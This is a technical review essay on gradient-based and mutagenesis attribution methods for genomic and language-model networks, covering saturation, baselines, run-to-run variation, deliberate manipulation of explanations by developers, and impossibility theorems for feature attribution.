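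Real data have no planted motifs, so for ten experiments on protein binding, Majdandzic and colleagues trained 50 slightly different networks and used the average of their saliency maps as a stand-in for the truth. Positions with larger angles improved more after the correction. Large angles also occurred in DeepSTARR, in Basset (which predicts DNA accessibility in 161 cell types and tissues), and in networks that predict accessibility along the genome. The corrected example maps for these models show cleaner motifs, but the researchers chose examples with large angles and a clear improvement, and the change can be slight in individual cases.

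### A replacement is a jump

Subtracting the mean cannot help when the output curves between two letters. Suppose a network adds up evidence into a score *s* and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). A sequence with a score of 6 has a probability of 0.998. A substitution that lowers the score from 6 to 2 lowers the probability to 0.881, a change of −0.117. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.010, which is about 12 times too small.

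The predicted effect can also be too large. If the sequence starts at a score of 0, the slope is 0.25 and the prediction for the same substitution is −1.0, which would take the probability from 0.5 to −0.5. The true change is −0.48.

Within a single sequence of this kind, the gradient still ranks the substitutions correctly, because the slope multiplies all their effects on the score by the same factor, but it gets their relative sizes wrong. From a starting score of 6, a substitution that lowers the score by 4 reduces the probability 7.5 times as much as one that lowers it by 2, whereas the gradient predicts a drop only twice as large.

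One remedy is to differentiate the score before the sigmoid. In this example the gradient then predicts −4, which is exact. In *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning*, Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict where the MEIS proteins bind more or less strongly in one tissue of the mouse embryo than in others. They then checked whether the highest-scoring letters coincided with places where a partner protein, HOXA2, binds in an experiment held out of training. Both integrated gradients and ISM located these places significantly better when applied to the values before the final softmax, the counterpart of the sigmoid for several classes. ISM measures the jump correctly in either case, but when the probability is saturated, the jump is a poor guide to the underlying evidence.

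This remedy works only for saturation at the output, but the two redundant sites in the earlier example saturate the network internally. While site B is intact, both the gradient and ISM give site A a score of 0. Close agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that a low-scoring letter is unimportant in other sequences.

### When first-order estimates match mutagenesis

The sigmoid example shows that a gradient can badly misjudge a replacement, but we need to test trained networks to learn how often this happens. Sasse and colleagues tested a network that reads 251 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible the DNA is in 81 types of mouse cell. They compared *G<sub>b</sub>* − *G<sub>a</sub>* with the true ISM values in every cell type for 9,158 regions on a chromosome held out of training, a total of 741,798 pairs of maps. The mean correlation was 0.7, and 87% of the pairs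 had a correlation of at least 0.6. The differences consistently matched ISM better than the raw gradient did.

The saving in time is enormous. For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, ISM took 6,127 seconds and the Taylor estimate took 0.75.

A correlation of 0.7 means that the Taylor estimate accounts for about half of the variance in the ISM scores. Sasse and colleagues consider this sufficient for learning which motifs a model uses, because the ISM maps of two copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, correlate at only 0.58. That standard is sensible for a biologist who would be equally happy with either copy, but it is too lenient for testing whether the estimate is faithful to a particular network. The two copies are different functions, so their ISM maps can differ and still both be exactly right, whereas a gap between the Taylor estimate and ISM on the same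 network is an error. Correlation also ignores scale, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size.

The Taylor estimate tends to match ISM less well in networks that predict better. During training, the mean correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh pass, when accuracy on held-out DNA was highest. Of all the training-set sizes, 5% of the data gave the best match but worse predictions. Switching to AdamW, a training algorithm that shrinks the weights, raised the correlation to 0.82 but made predictions worse. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the weaker networks had learned mostly additive effects, which a linear estimate captures, and that the better ones had also learned how letters interact. If so, a sequence where the Taylor estimate and ISM disagree is a good place to look for strong interactions.

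Using ReLU activations throughout lowered the correlation to 0.61 without hurting predictions, so the correlation depends on more than accuracy. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, and the gradient describes only the piece that contains the input. Replacing a letter can easily move the input to a different piece.

Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found a more severe version of the problem. They trained two networks of the same general design to distinguish RNA that codes for protein from RNA that does not. One learned only to classify, while the other also learned to output the protein sequence and classified better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911. Gradient-based estimates matched ISM acceptably for the classification-only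 network but relatively poorly for the better classifier, where even the best method they tried did substantially worse than the worst method on the classification-only network.

Variation between training runs can't explain why the better network's gradient was less useful than the simpler network's. Separately trained copies of the better network responded to mutations more consistently, with a median correlation of 0.857 between their ISM maps, compared with 0.526 for the simpler network.

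Valencia and Hendrix improved on the Taylor estimate by averaging gradients over part of a path. To estimate the effect of mutations to G, for instance, they moved the whole input towards a sequence made only of Gs and stopped a quarter of the way there, or a tenth for the simpler network. Stopping early makes sense because moving further towards all Gs also changes every other position. For the better network, the estimates remained unreliable for individual RNA molecules, but averaging the scores across many molecules in 25 bins along the sequence raised the correlation with ISM to 0.83 for coding RNA and 0.97 for non-coding RNA. They advise checking gradient estimates against direct mutations before relying on them, which requires ISM on only a sample of the sequences.

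### Paths through inputs that are not sequences

Integrated gradients accounts for curvature in the output by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. In the sigmoid example, a path between the original and the mutated sequence would recover the full change of 0.117. However, the method relies on gradients at intermediate points where the network had no training data, and the choice of baseline determines which points those are.

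The table shows what the four numbers at one position look like halfway along the path, when the input has an A there.

| Baseline | Halfway to A | Sum | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Majdandzic and colleagues |
| 0.25 for every letter | (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) | 1 | Valencia and Hendrix |
| A shuffled copy of the input, with C at this position | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | Majdandzic and colleagues |
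| A real genomic region, with C at this position | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | Phuycharoen and colleagues |

None of the halfway points is a letter, but the path from zeros has the further fault of leaving the simplex. With a baseline of zeros, adding the earlier term *c*(*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub> + *x*<sub>G</sub> + *x*<sub>T</sub> − 1) raises the position's score by *c*, although the network's predictions for all sequences stay the same. With a sequence as the baseline, the entry for A rises by 1 and the entry for C falls by 1, so the term's contributions, +*c* and −*c*, cancel when added together.

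A comparison with a real or shuffled sequence is also easier to interpret. Shuffling keeps the number of each letter but destroys most motifs, so the scores reflect how the input differs from a random sequence with the same composition. A single shuffled copy is not enough, because any position where it has the same letter as the input scores exactly zero. With equal letter frequencies, that is a quarter of all positions. Majdandzic and colleagues averaged over ten shuffled copies.

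Phuycharoen and colleagues compared two kinds of baseline for integrated gradients: zeros, and ten real regions that were active in the genome but showed no MEIS binding. The real regions were consistently better for locating HOXA2 sites. It could take as many as 512 steps along the path for the scores to sum to within 5% of the change in output, but 16 steps located the HOXA2 sites almost as well. ISM, which needs neither a path nor a baseline, performed at least as well as integrated gradients.

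Some variants keep the same straight path but weight the gradients along it differently. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over many baselines on the line between the original baseline and the input. This average equals a path integral that weights the gradient at each point in proportion to the share of baselines that lie before it, so gradients closer to the input count more.

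### Repairs for word embeddings

Language models have a similar problem. A model converts each word into a vector of several hundred numbers, its embedding, and most points between two embeddings correspond to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line between the original word and the baseline with a path that stays close to real words. The method picks an anchor word from the original word's nearest neighbours. It adjusts the anchor's vector so that every number lies between its values in the original word and the baseline, then repeats the search from the anchor.

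The adjusted points are closer to words but still aren't words. With the DistilBERT model on a set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three collections of reviews. They measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the highest-scoring 20% of words, and also tried keeping only those words. Their method beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection.

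Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with a different baseline and got the opposite result. Sanyal and Ren had used the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short inputs. Enguehard used the mask token, which stands in for hidden words when models such as BERT learn to guess them. With this baseline, plain integrated gradients beat the discretized version in 26 of 27 comparisons (nine combinations, three measures each). Enguehard takes this as evidence that the discreteness of words is not an important factor. It seems safer to conclude only that, on these models, using a baseline the model had learned to treat as missing information mattered more than keeping the path close to words.

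The evidence on paths is still mixed. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, tried another path close to real words and reported better results than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment classification and question answering. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) omits the discretized method because it brought no consistent gain on the RoBERTa model, and instead considers mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines.

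A mask token is a useful baseline only if the model was trained with one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model trained on masked words throughout, and points out that autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next word from the previous ones, have no equivalent. For these models, a zero vector or a padding token is an unfamiliar input and does not signal missing information.

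*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the gradient at the input, which requires no baseline or path. It scores a word by the most that a tiny shift of its embedding, in any direction, could change a chosen feature of the prediction. In tests that removed words from the input of six language models, two versions of this score identified influential words significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. The score does not estimate the effect of any particular replacement, because the direction that causes the largest change may not lead towards another word.

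Enguehard's own method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its true embedding while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. This avoids intermediate sentences in which every word is half missing. It scored higher than plain integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations on the test that removes important words. But the contributions along a path always sum to the difference between its two ends, and here the ends differ by one word. As Enguehard notes, the scores for that word's embedding sum to

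$$F(x)-F(x\text{ with word }i\text{ masked})$$

Before the final rescaling, the method measures the effect of masking one word, just as ISM measures the effect of replacing one letter. Running the model on the original and masked sentences gives the same number and requires no gradients. Unsurprisingly, the method also does well on tests that mask words.

### Scores that add up and scores that predict a replacement

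Enguehard's scores do not sum to the effect of masking the whole sentence. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) treat this as a defect of all methods that change one part at a time, because the effects generally do not add up when the parts interact. The two redundant sites are a simple example of this.

Integrated gradients gives each of them 0.5. These scores add up to the correct total of 1, but they mispredict both single replacements, each of which has an effect of 0. No method could give scores that both match those effects and sum to 1. Integrated gradients divides up the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline, and a score equals the effect of a single replacement only in special cases, such as a purely additive model. A longer path therefore does not make integrated gradients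 a better estimate of ISM.

For people who do want to explain that difference, Niwarthana and colleagues offer a path with more support in the data. Their model predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. Each variant is coded as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies a person carries, and the network has an embedding for each value. They object that the discretized method keeps each variant plausible on its own but can combine them in a way that nobody carries. Their own path goes from a healthy person to the patient through other people in the study, moving only between people with similar genotypes. The scores still add up exactly, because each stretch of the path begins where the previous one ended. On tests that alter the highest-ranked variants, their method was more faithful than both integrated gradients and its discretized version.

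The path still crosses unobserved points between one person and the next, and it is little better than a straight line if nobody in the study is genetically close to the patient. This would usually be the case for regulatory DNA, where two unrelated sequences of 200 letters differ at about 150 positions.

For DNA, a simpler solution is to change the baseline into the input one letter at a time, so that every intermediate point is a sequence, and record the change in output at each step. These changes add up exactly to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, and calculating them requires no gradients. However, they depend on the order in which the letters are changed. If two sites are redundant, the site that appears first scores 1 and the other scores 0. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, which is 0.5 for each site. With 150 differing letters, each order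 takes 151 runs of the network.

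## Why do networks that predict equally well give different attributions?

Two networks can give the same output for every DNA sequence and still have completely different saliency maps, because the gradient depends on what a network computes for inputs that lie between the encoded sequences. Accuracy tests don't include those inputs.

### Equal predictions, different gradients

Let *F* be a trained network and let *x* be one entry of its one-hot input, such as the entry for A at position 50. Build a second network by adding one term:

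$$\tilde F = F + c\,x(1-x)$$

In every sequence, *x* is either 0 or 1, so the added term is zero and the two networks make identical predictions. But the term's derivative is *c*(1 − 2*x*), which equals *c* when the letter is absent and −*c* when it is present. Since *c* can be any number, adding the term can shift the derivative for this entry by any amount.

Subtracting the mean over the four letters does not remove the shift. In the earlier example, a position with an A had derivatives (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6), and the A's corrected score was 0.15. Adding the term with *c* = −1 raises the first derivative to 1.9 and the corrected score to 0.9. The predicted effect of replacing A with C changes from −0.2 to −1.2, although the true effect is the same in both networks. ISM gives both networks the same map because it runs them only on sequences.

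We can also replace the constant *c* with a function *h* of the whole input. The derivative with respect to *x* then shifts by *h*(1 − 2*x*) at every sequence, because the other term from the product rule contains the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at every sequence. By adding one such term for each entry, we could give every sequence any saliency map we chose without changing any predictions.

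Averaging gradients only partly solves this problem. SmoothGrad shifts by exactly as much as the saliency map, because the average of *c*(1 − 2*x*) over symmetric noise equals its value at the input. Noise removes only ripples that are narrow compared with the noise. Integrated gradients cancels the term *c* · *x*(1 − *x*) when *x* goes from 0 to 1 along the path, since the term is zero at both ends, but it does not cancel *c* · *x*(1 − *x*) · *y*, where *y* is an entry at another position. If both letters are present in the input and absent from the baseline, this second term lowers the score of *x* by *c*/6 and raises the score of *y* by the same amount.

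Nobody adds such terms to a working model of DNA. How much of this freedom ordinary training leaves is a question for experiments.

### Overfitting that does not hurt predictions

Seitz and colleagues compared one network with itself at two stages of training. The network had three convolutional layers and learned to recognise DNA that the human protein GABPA binds, using 11,022 training sequences of 200 letters each. Its performance on a separate validation set was best after 11 passes through the training data. They saved that version and trained the network for another 200 passes. By then it classified the training sequences almost perfectly, while its validation performance had levelled off. Researchers call this benign overfitting, meaning that the network fits the noise in its training data but predicts new data about as well as before.

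The attribution maps still changed. For 100 random test sequences, Seitz and colleagues computed maps from both versions with saliency maps, SmoothGrad, DeepSHAP and SQUID, their surrogate method based on mutated sequences. For each method, they measured the straight-line distance between each sequence's two maps. SQUID's maps changed significantly less than those from each of the other three methods (*P* < 0.001).

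This is good evidence that the gradient can change substantially while accuracy stays flat. It is weaker evidence that SQUID's maps are better, because an average over 100,000 mutated sequences will usually change less than a slope at a single point, regardless of which one answers the biologist's question. The comparison also left out ISM, which would have helped to separate changes in the network's outputs for sequences from changes in its outputs for inputs between them.

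### Choosing among accurate networks

Training for too long is only one source of variation. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) trained 390 networks with different designs and training methods on artificial sequences with planted motifs. Of these, 327 reached an AUROC of at least 0.97, meaning that each gave a random positive sequence a higher output than a random negative one at least 97% of the time.

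They scored each network's saliency maps by a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal was the average score of the letters in planted motifs, and the noise was the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. Test accuracy did not correlate with this ratio. Among networks trained with noisy inputs, for example, two designs had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.981 but ratios of 0.94 and 2.98. These designs differed only in the first layer's activation function and in batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. An exponential activation in the first layer gave a higher average ratio than a ReLU in all 13 comparisons where everything else was equal.

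For real DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues proposed choosing networks by how consistent their maps are. One of their two measures takes the top-scoring 10% of positions in each map and counts the six-letter words found there. If *p*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w* in these stretches and *q*(*w*) its frequency in the sequences as a whole, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

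$$\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The word-count measure is large when a few words dominate the high-scoring stretches, as they should if the network relies on motifs. The other measure averages the scores of three neighbouring positions and measures how tightly the resulting patterns cluster. Both broadly tracked the signal-to-noise ratio, though the word count sometimes ranked networks in the wrong order. With batch normalisation and standard training, the word count was higher for the ReLU networks (1.10 against 0.76), although their signal-to-noise ratio was lower (1.48 against 2.45). The clustering measure ranked these two correctly.

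The same pattern appeared in 26 existing networks that predict DNA accessibility in human cells. The most accurate network's predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements, and its clustering score was 0.257. A simpler network had a correlation of only 0.596, but its clustering score was 0.529, about twice as high.

That result is not a reason to prefer the simpler network in every case. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well will score higher on consistency than one that has learned many. A motif whose effect depends on its surroundings also looks inconsistent, even if the network has learned that effect correctly. Consistency measures can help rule out networks with noisy maps, but they give higher scores to the kind of map biologists already expect to see.

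### When networks disagree about sequences too

The *x*(1 − *x*) term doesn't affect ISM because the two networks in that derivation agree on every sequence. Separately trained networks agree only approximately, and mainly on sequences like those in the training data. In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of Basenji2 that differed only in their random seeds. Basenji2 reads 131,072 letters and predicts thousands of measurements of gene activity. On stretches of the human reference genome held out of training, the predictions of two copies typically correlated above 0.9.

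The copies agreed much less about the effects of mutations. Bajwa and colleagues used each copy to predict whether certain genetic variants raise or lower a gene's activity, choosing variants whose direction of effect had been estimated from human data. At least one copy disagreed with the others for 55% of the variants, compared with the 94% expected if each copy had guessed at random. Agreement did not guarantee a correct prediction, since all five copies were right for 29% of the variants and all five were wrong for 16%.

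The copies' saliency maps, by contrast, tended to highlight the same regions for a gene. Networks can therefore identify the same stretches of DNA as important but predict different effects from changing one letter there. Bajwa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they inserted motifs near genes. The copies' predictions differed more often on the direction of a mutation's effect than on the direction of the whole motif's effect.

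Running ISM on several trained copies helps to show why their attributions differ. If the saliency maps differ but the ISM maps match, the networks differ mainly at inputs that lie between valid sequences. If the ISM maps also differ, as they often did in the networks of Sasse and colleagues, the networks predict different effects for the same mutations, and improving the attribution method won't show which predictions are right.

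Attributions also vary between networks for other kinds of input. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. Even after they averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 people, a typical variant's score varied between networks by 38–46% of its mean, depending on the attribution method. For text, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares ten fine-tuned copies of a model and finds that some attribution methods favour certain words or positions independently of the model.

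The problem also occurs with methods that don't use gradients. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP on models that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and found that SHAP can attribute identical predictions from different models to different features. SHAP substitutes feature values, which can create combinations on which the models' predictions were never compared.

### Deliberate manipulation

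In 2020, three groups showed how far someone could deliberately exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) considers data that lie on a surface of *d* dimensions inside an input space of *D* dimensions. Photographs are usually thought to be like this, since most arrangements of pixels don't form a recognizable image. Training determines how a network responds along the surface but not in the directions that leave it. The paper proves that, for any such network and any target map, some other network has the same outputs on all the data and gradient maps close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between these maps and the target is at most *d*/*D*.

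The motivating case is a bank whose model discriminates by gender. Suppose the model's inputs include income and tax, and tax is always the same share of income. The data then cannot determine how the model weighs one against the other, so the bank could choose weights that make both look far more important than gender.

DNA is an extreme case, because sequences are isolated points and *d* is zero. This also limits Anders and colleagues' remedy of keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. Subtracting the mean over letters is the same kind of projection, but it leaves the *x*(1 − *x*) term in place because the data lie only at the corners of the simplex.

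Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found another freedom in the softmax, which turns a classifier's raw values *f<sub>i</sub>*, one for each class, into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every *f<sub>i</sub>* multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each raw value changes by the gradient of *g*. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. Maps from the altered model's raw values kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps from its probabilities did not change.

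This complicates the earlier advice to avoid saturation by explaining the values before the softmax. ISM has the same problem, because *g* also changes the raw values on real sequences. Explaining the difference between two classes' raw values avoids both difficulties, since *g* cancels. No such *g* can be added to a network with a single sigmoid output, because its probability determines its score.

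*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea by combining a text classifier with a second network that hardly affected the predictions but had large gradients on irrelevant words. The combined model agreed with the original on 99% of film reviews, but the first word got the highest gradient saliency score in 99.5% of reviews, compared with 8.3% for the original. SmoothGrad ranked the first word highest almost as often in the combined model. Integrated gradients did so in only 2.8% of reviews, compared with 2.2% for the original, though the figure rose to 48% in another version of the combined model.

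These results concern what a dishonest developer could do, and they do not show that ordinary gradients are arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of normally trained networks are as orderly as they are. They suggest that an image classifier's raw outputs also act as a rough model of what pictures in each class look like. When they trained networks to improve this implicit model, the gradients became more structured and did better in tests of explanation, and the gradients deteriorated when they made the model worse. If they are right, a clean saliency map may show what is typical of a class rather than what the network uses to tell it from the others.

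### Smoother networks

Researchers who want more reliable gradients can change the network instead of the attribution method. The mathematics is simplest for a network with one layer, *F*(*x*) = *H*(*w* · *x*), where *H* is a smooth activation function. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that the saliency maps of two inputs *x* and *x*′ then satisfy

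$$\|\nabla F(x')-\nabla F(x)\|\;\le\;\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The map is stable if the activation function bends gently and the weights are small.

Adversarial training is a common way to make a network less sensitive. At each step, an algorithm looks for the small change to the input that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered input. If each number in the input may change by at most ε, the error *L* can rise by about

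$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Training a network to resist tiny changes in its input penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives. This penalty pushes many small derivatives towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this effect to explain why robust image classifiers have sparse saliency maps. The penalty also discourages terms like *x*(1 − *x*), whose slope at a sequence makes the output sensitive to such changes.

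On three image datasets, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps and integrated gradients sparser, and steadier when they added noise to the input. But it also made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the values inside the network with a Gaussian filter reduced this relative change in all six comparisons, though never to the level of an ordinary network. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 90.9% to 80.5%.

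The results for DNA are less encouraging. The table gives average results from Majdandzic and colleagues for networks without batch normalisation.

| Training | AUROC | Signal-to-noise, exponential first layer | Signal-to-noise, ReLU first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.97–0.98 | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 0.98 | 2.49 | 0.94 |
| Penalty on large weights (spectral norm) | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
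| Adversarial | 0.97–0.98 | 1.15 | 0.47 |

Adversarial training gave the worst maps in both columns, while random noise and the weight penalty gave better maps than standard training. The weight penalty did not have this advantage in networks with batch normalisation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also warns that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations on data other than images, where people may not recognise the features that make a network robust.

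### Averages over several networks

Averaging the maps of several networks reduces the variation that comes from random starting weights. If that variation is independent across ten networks, averaging divides its standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2.

Running ten networks is slow, so Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, trained a single "student" network to predict both the average output of ten networks and the spread between them. Students with different starting weights gave more similar attribution maps than normally trained networks did, even after the maps were rescaled to remove differences in overall size. The students' maps were also closer to the average map of the original ten. Zhou and colleagues assume, without testing it, that this average best reflects the biology. Averaging cannot remove errors the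 networks share, such as those on the variants that all five copies of Basenji2 got wrong.

### Does a stable map describe the network better?

Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly argues that, in robust training, a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region.

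The answer also depends on what was smoothed. Smoothing the explanation doesn't change the network, so the map may no longer reflect what the network computes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap". They note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, in which case a noisy-looking map may be accurate and a smooth one wrong.

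Smoothing the network avoids that gap, but the map then describes a different network. A gradient is always the correct slope of its own network, so robust training cannot make it more faithful in that sense, but it can make the slope a better guide to larger changes in the input. Sasse and colleagues saw this with a training method that shrinks the weights, which brought gradient estimates closer to ISM but somewhat reduced accuracy. For images, Bhusal and colleagues report that their filter did not reduce faithfulness on ROAD, a benchmark that removes pixels in order of their scores. The 65 people in their study also found the smoothed maps more trustworthy, but this is evidence that the maps are plausible rather than faithful.

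Stability and accuracy can also change separately. When Reynolds and Pan added SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, the variation between networks fell only from 46% to 43%, but the share of planted dominant variants that ranked in the top 1% rose from 39% to 99%. (A variant is dominant if one copy has about the same effect as two.) For plain saliency maps, SmoothGrad slightly increased the variation and left that share at 99%.

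Averaging the attribution maps of several networks gives the exact map of the ensemble's average output, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The same holds for ISM and for integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. The averaged map therefore suits a biologist who also uses the ensemble to make predictions. But an engineer who needs to know why one deployed network made a mistake has to explain that network, including any quirks the other nine do not share.

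## What can be proved about a model from a local explanation?

Many different models can share one attribution map, so even a perfectly computed map doesn't identify the model that produced it. The map proves only what all those models have in common. For example, it proves how the model responds when a certain letter changes only if all of them respond to that change in the same way.

### Nearby behaviour from SHAP and integrated gradients

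Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the reading of an attribution map as a statistical test. A user wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near an input *x*, for instance that the output rises when feature *j* increases slightly, or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

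- specificity, the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true;
- sensitivity, the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true.

Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. Guessing without the scores always gives a total of 1, so the scores help only if some rule that uses them gives a total above 1.

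The main theorem is that no rule can do this if the attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness here means the scores sum to *F*(*x*) minus the average output over the baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

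The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes those that behave as hypothesised near *x* and continue piecewise linearly further out. The class of moderately sized ReLU networks satisfies the second assumption.

A one-feature example contains most of the proof. Let the input be *x* = 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks how the model behaves for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1.

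| Model | Output at 0 | at 0.9 | at 1 | at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near *x* | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Falling near *x* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Straight lines join the points. With a single feature, completeness allows only one score, *F*(1) − *F*(0), which is 0.5 for both models. The score is correct in both cases, but the user cannot tell from it whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

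The full proof does the same for any score. It keeps the model's hypothesised behaviour near *x* and changes its slope farther away until the average over the baseline produces the chosen score. For inputs with many features, it uses models that depend only on feature *j*, and linearity reduces these to the one-feature case. A feature can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it lowers the output near *x*, or a score of zero even if it has a strong local effect.

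The distant baseline causes the failure. The scores must account for the whole difference between *x* and the baseline, so they depend on how the model behaves between them. Shrinking the neighbourhood around *x* does not change that. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem only guarantees that an explanation fails in some region, whereas this failure can occur right around the input being explained.

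Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. The theorem implies that the values alone do not support that conclusion.

The problem also arises in models as simple as *F*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*. At the input *x* = 1, the slope is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above ½. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average *m*, completeness gives a score of *a*(1 − *m*) − 1. For *m* between ½ and 1, this score is positive only when *a* is above 1/(1 − *m*), which is greater than 2. So whenever *a* lies between ½ and 2, the score is negative although the output is increasing at *x* = 1. If *a* follows a standard normal distribution, this happens at least 28% of the time.

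### Why the plain gradient does better close to the input

The gradient distinguishes the two models in the table because their slopes at *x* = 1 are +1 and −1. It uses no baseline, and its scores need not sum to any particular value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to determine without error whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at the same task.

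How small the changes must be depends on the model. The proof derives the radius from each model's own behaviour, although the proposition is worded as if one radius would work for a whole class of models. No single radius can work for all differentiable models, since two models can have a slope of zero at *x* while one has a steep bump just beside *x*. A user who has only the gradient therefore does not know how far from *x* it still describes the model.

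Bilodeau and colleagues also trained and tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution scores correctly predicted which direction of change gives a higher output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

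SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a gradient to stay accurate over a larger distance.

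These experiments show that the theorem is relevant beyond contrived models, but they test only one use of the scores. A SHAP value that fails to predict the effect of a 10% change in a feature may still correctly describe how the input differs from the baseline.

### When is an explanation informative?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's predictions for other inputs. Their definition of an informative explanation compares what a user can rule out before and after seeing it.

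The user starts with a class ℱ of models that might be the true one, such as all linear functions. Seeing the prediction at *x*<sub>0</sub> removes the models that predict something else there, and seeing the explanation removes those that would have received a different explanation:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=F(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ g\text{ has the same explanation at }x_0\}$$

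The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, a random sample of inputs is one on which some model in the first set gives a combination of outputs that no model in the second set can give.

This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to exclude something in a tiny region that has nonzero probability. An explanation that only repeats the prediction fails. The gradient of a decision tree also fails, because the tree's output is constant except at its cuts. A gradient of zero rules out trees with a cut exactly at *x*<sub>0</sub>, but the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on the sample that were possible before.

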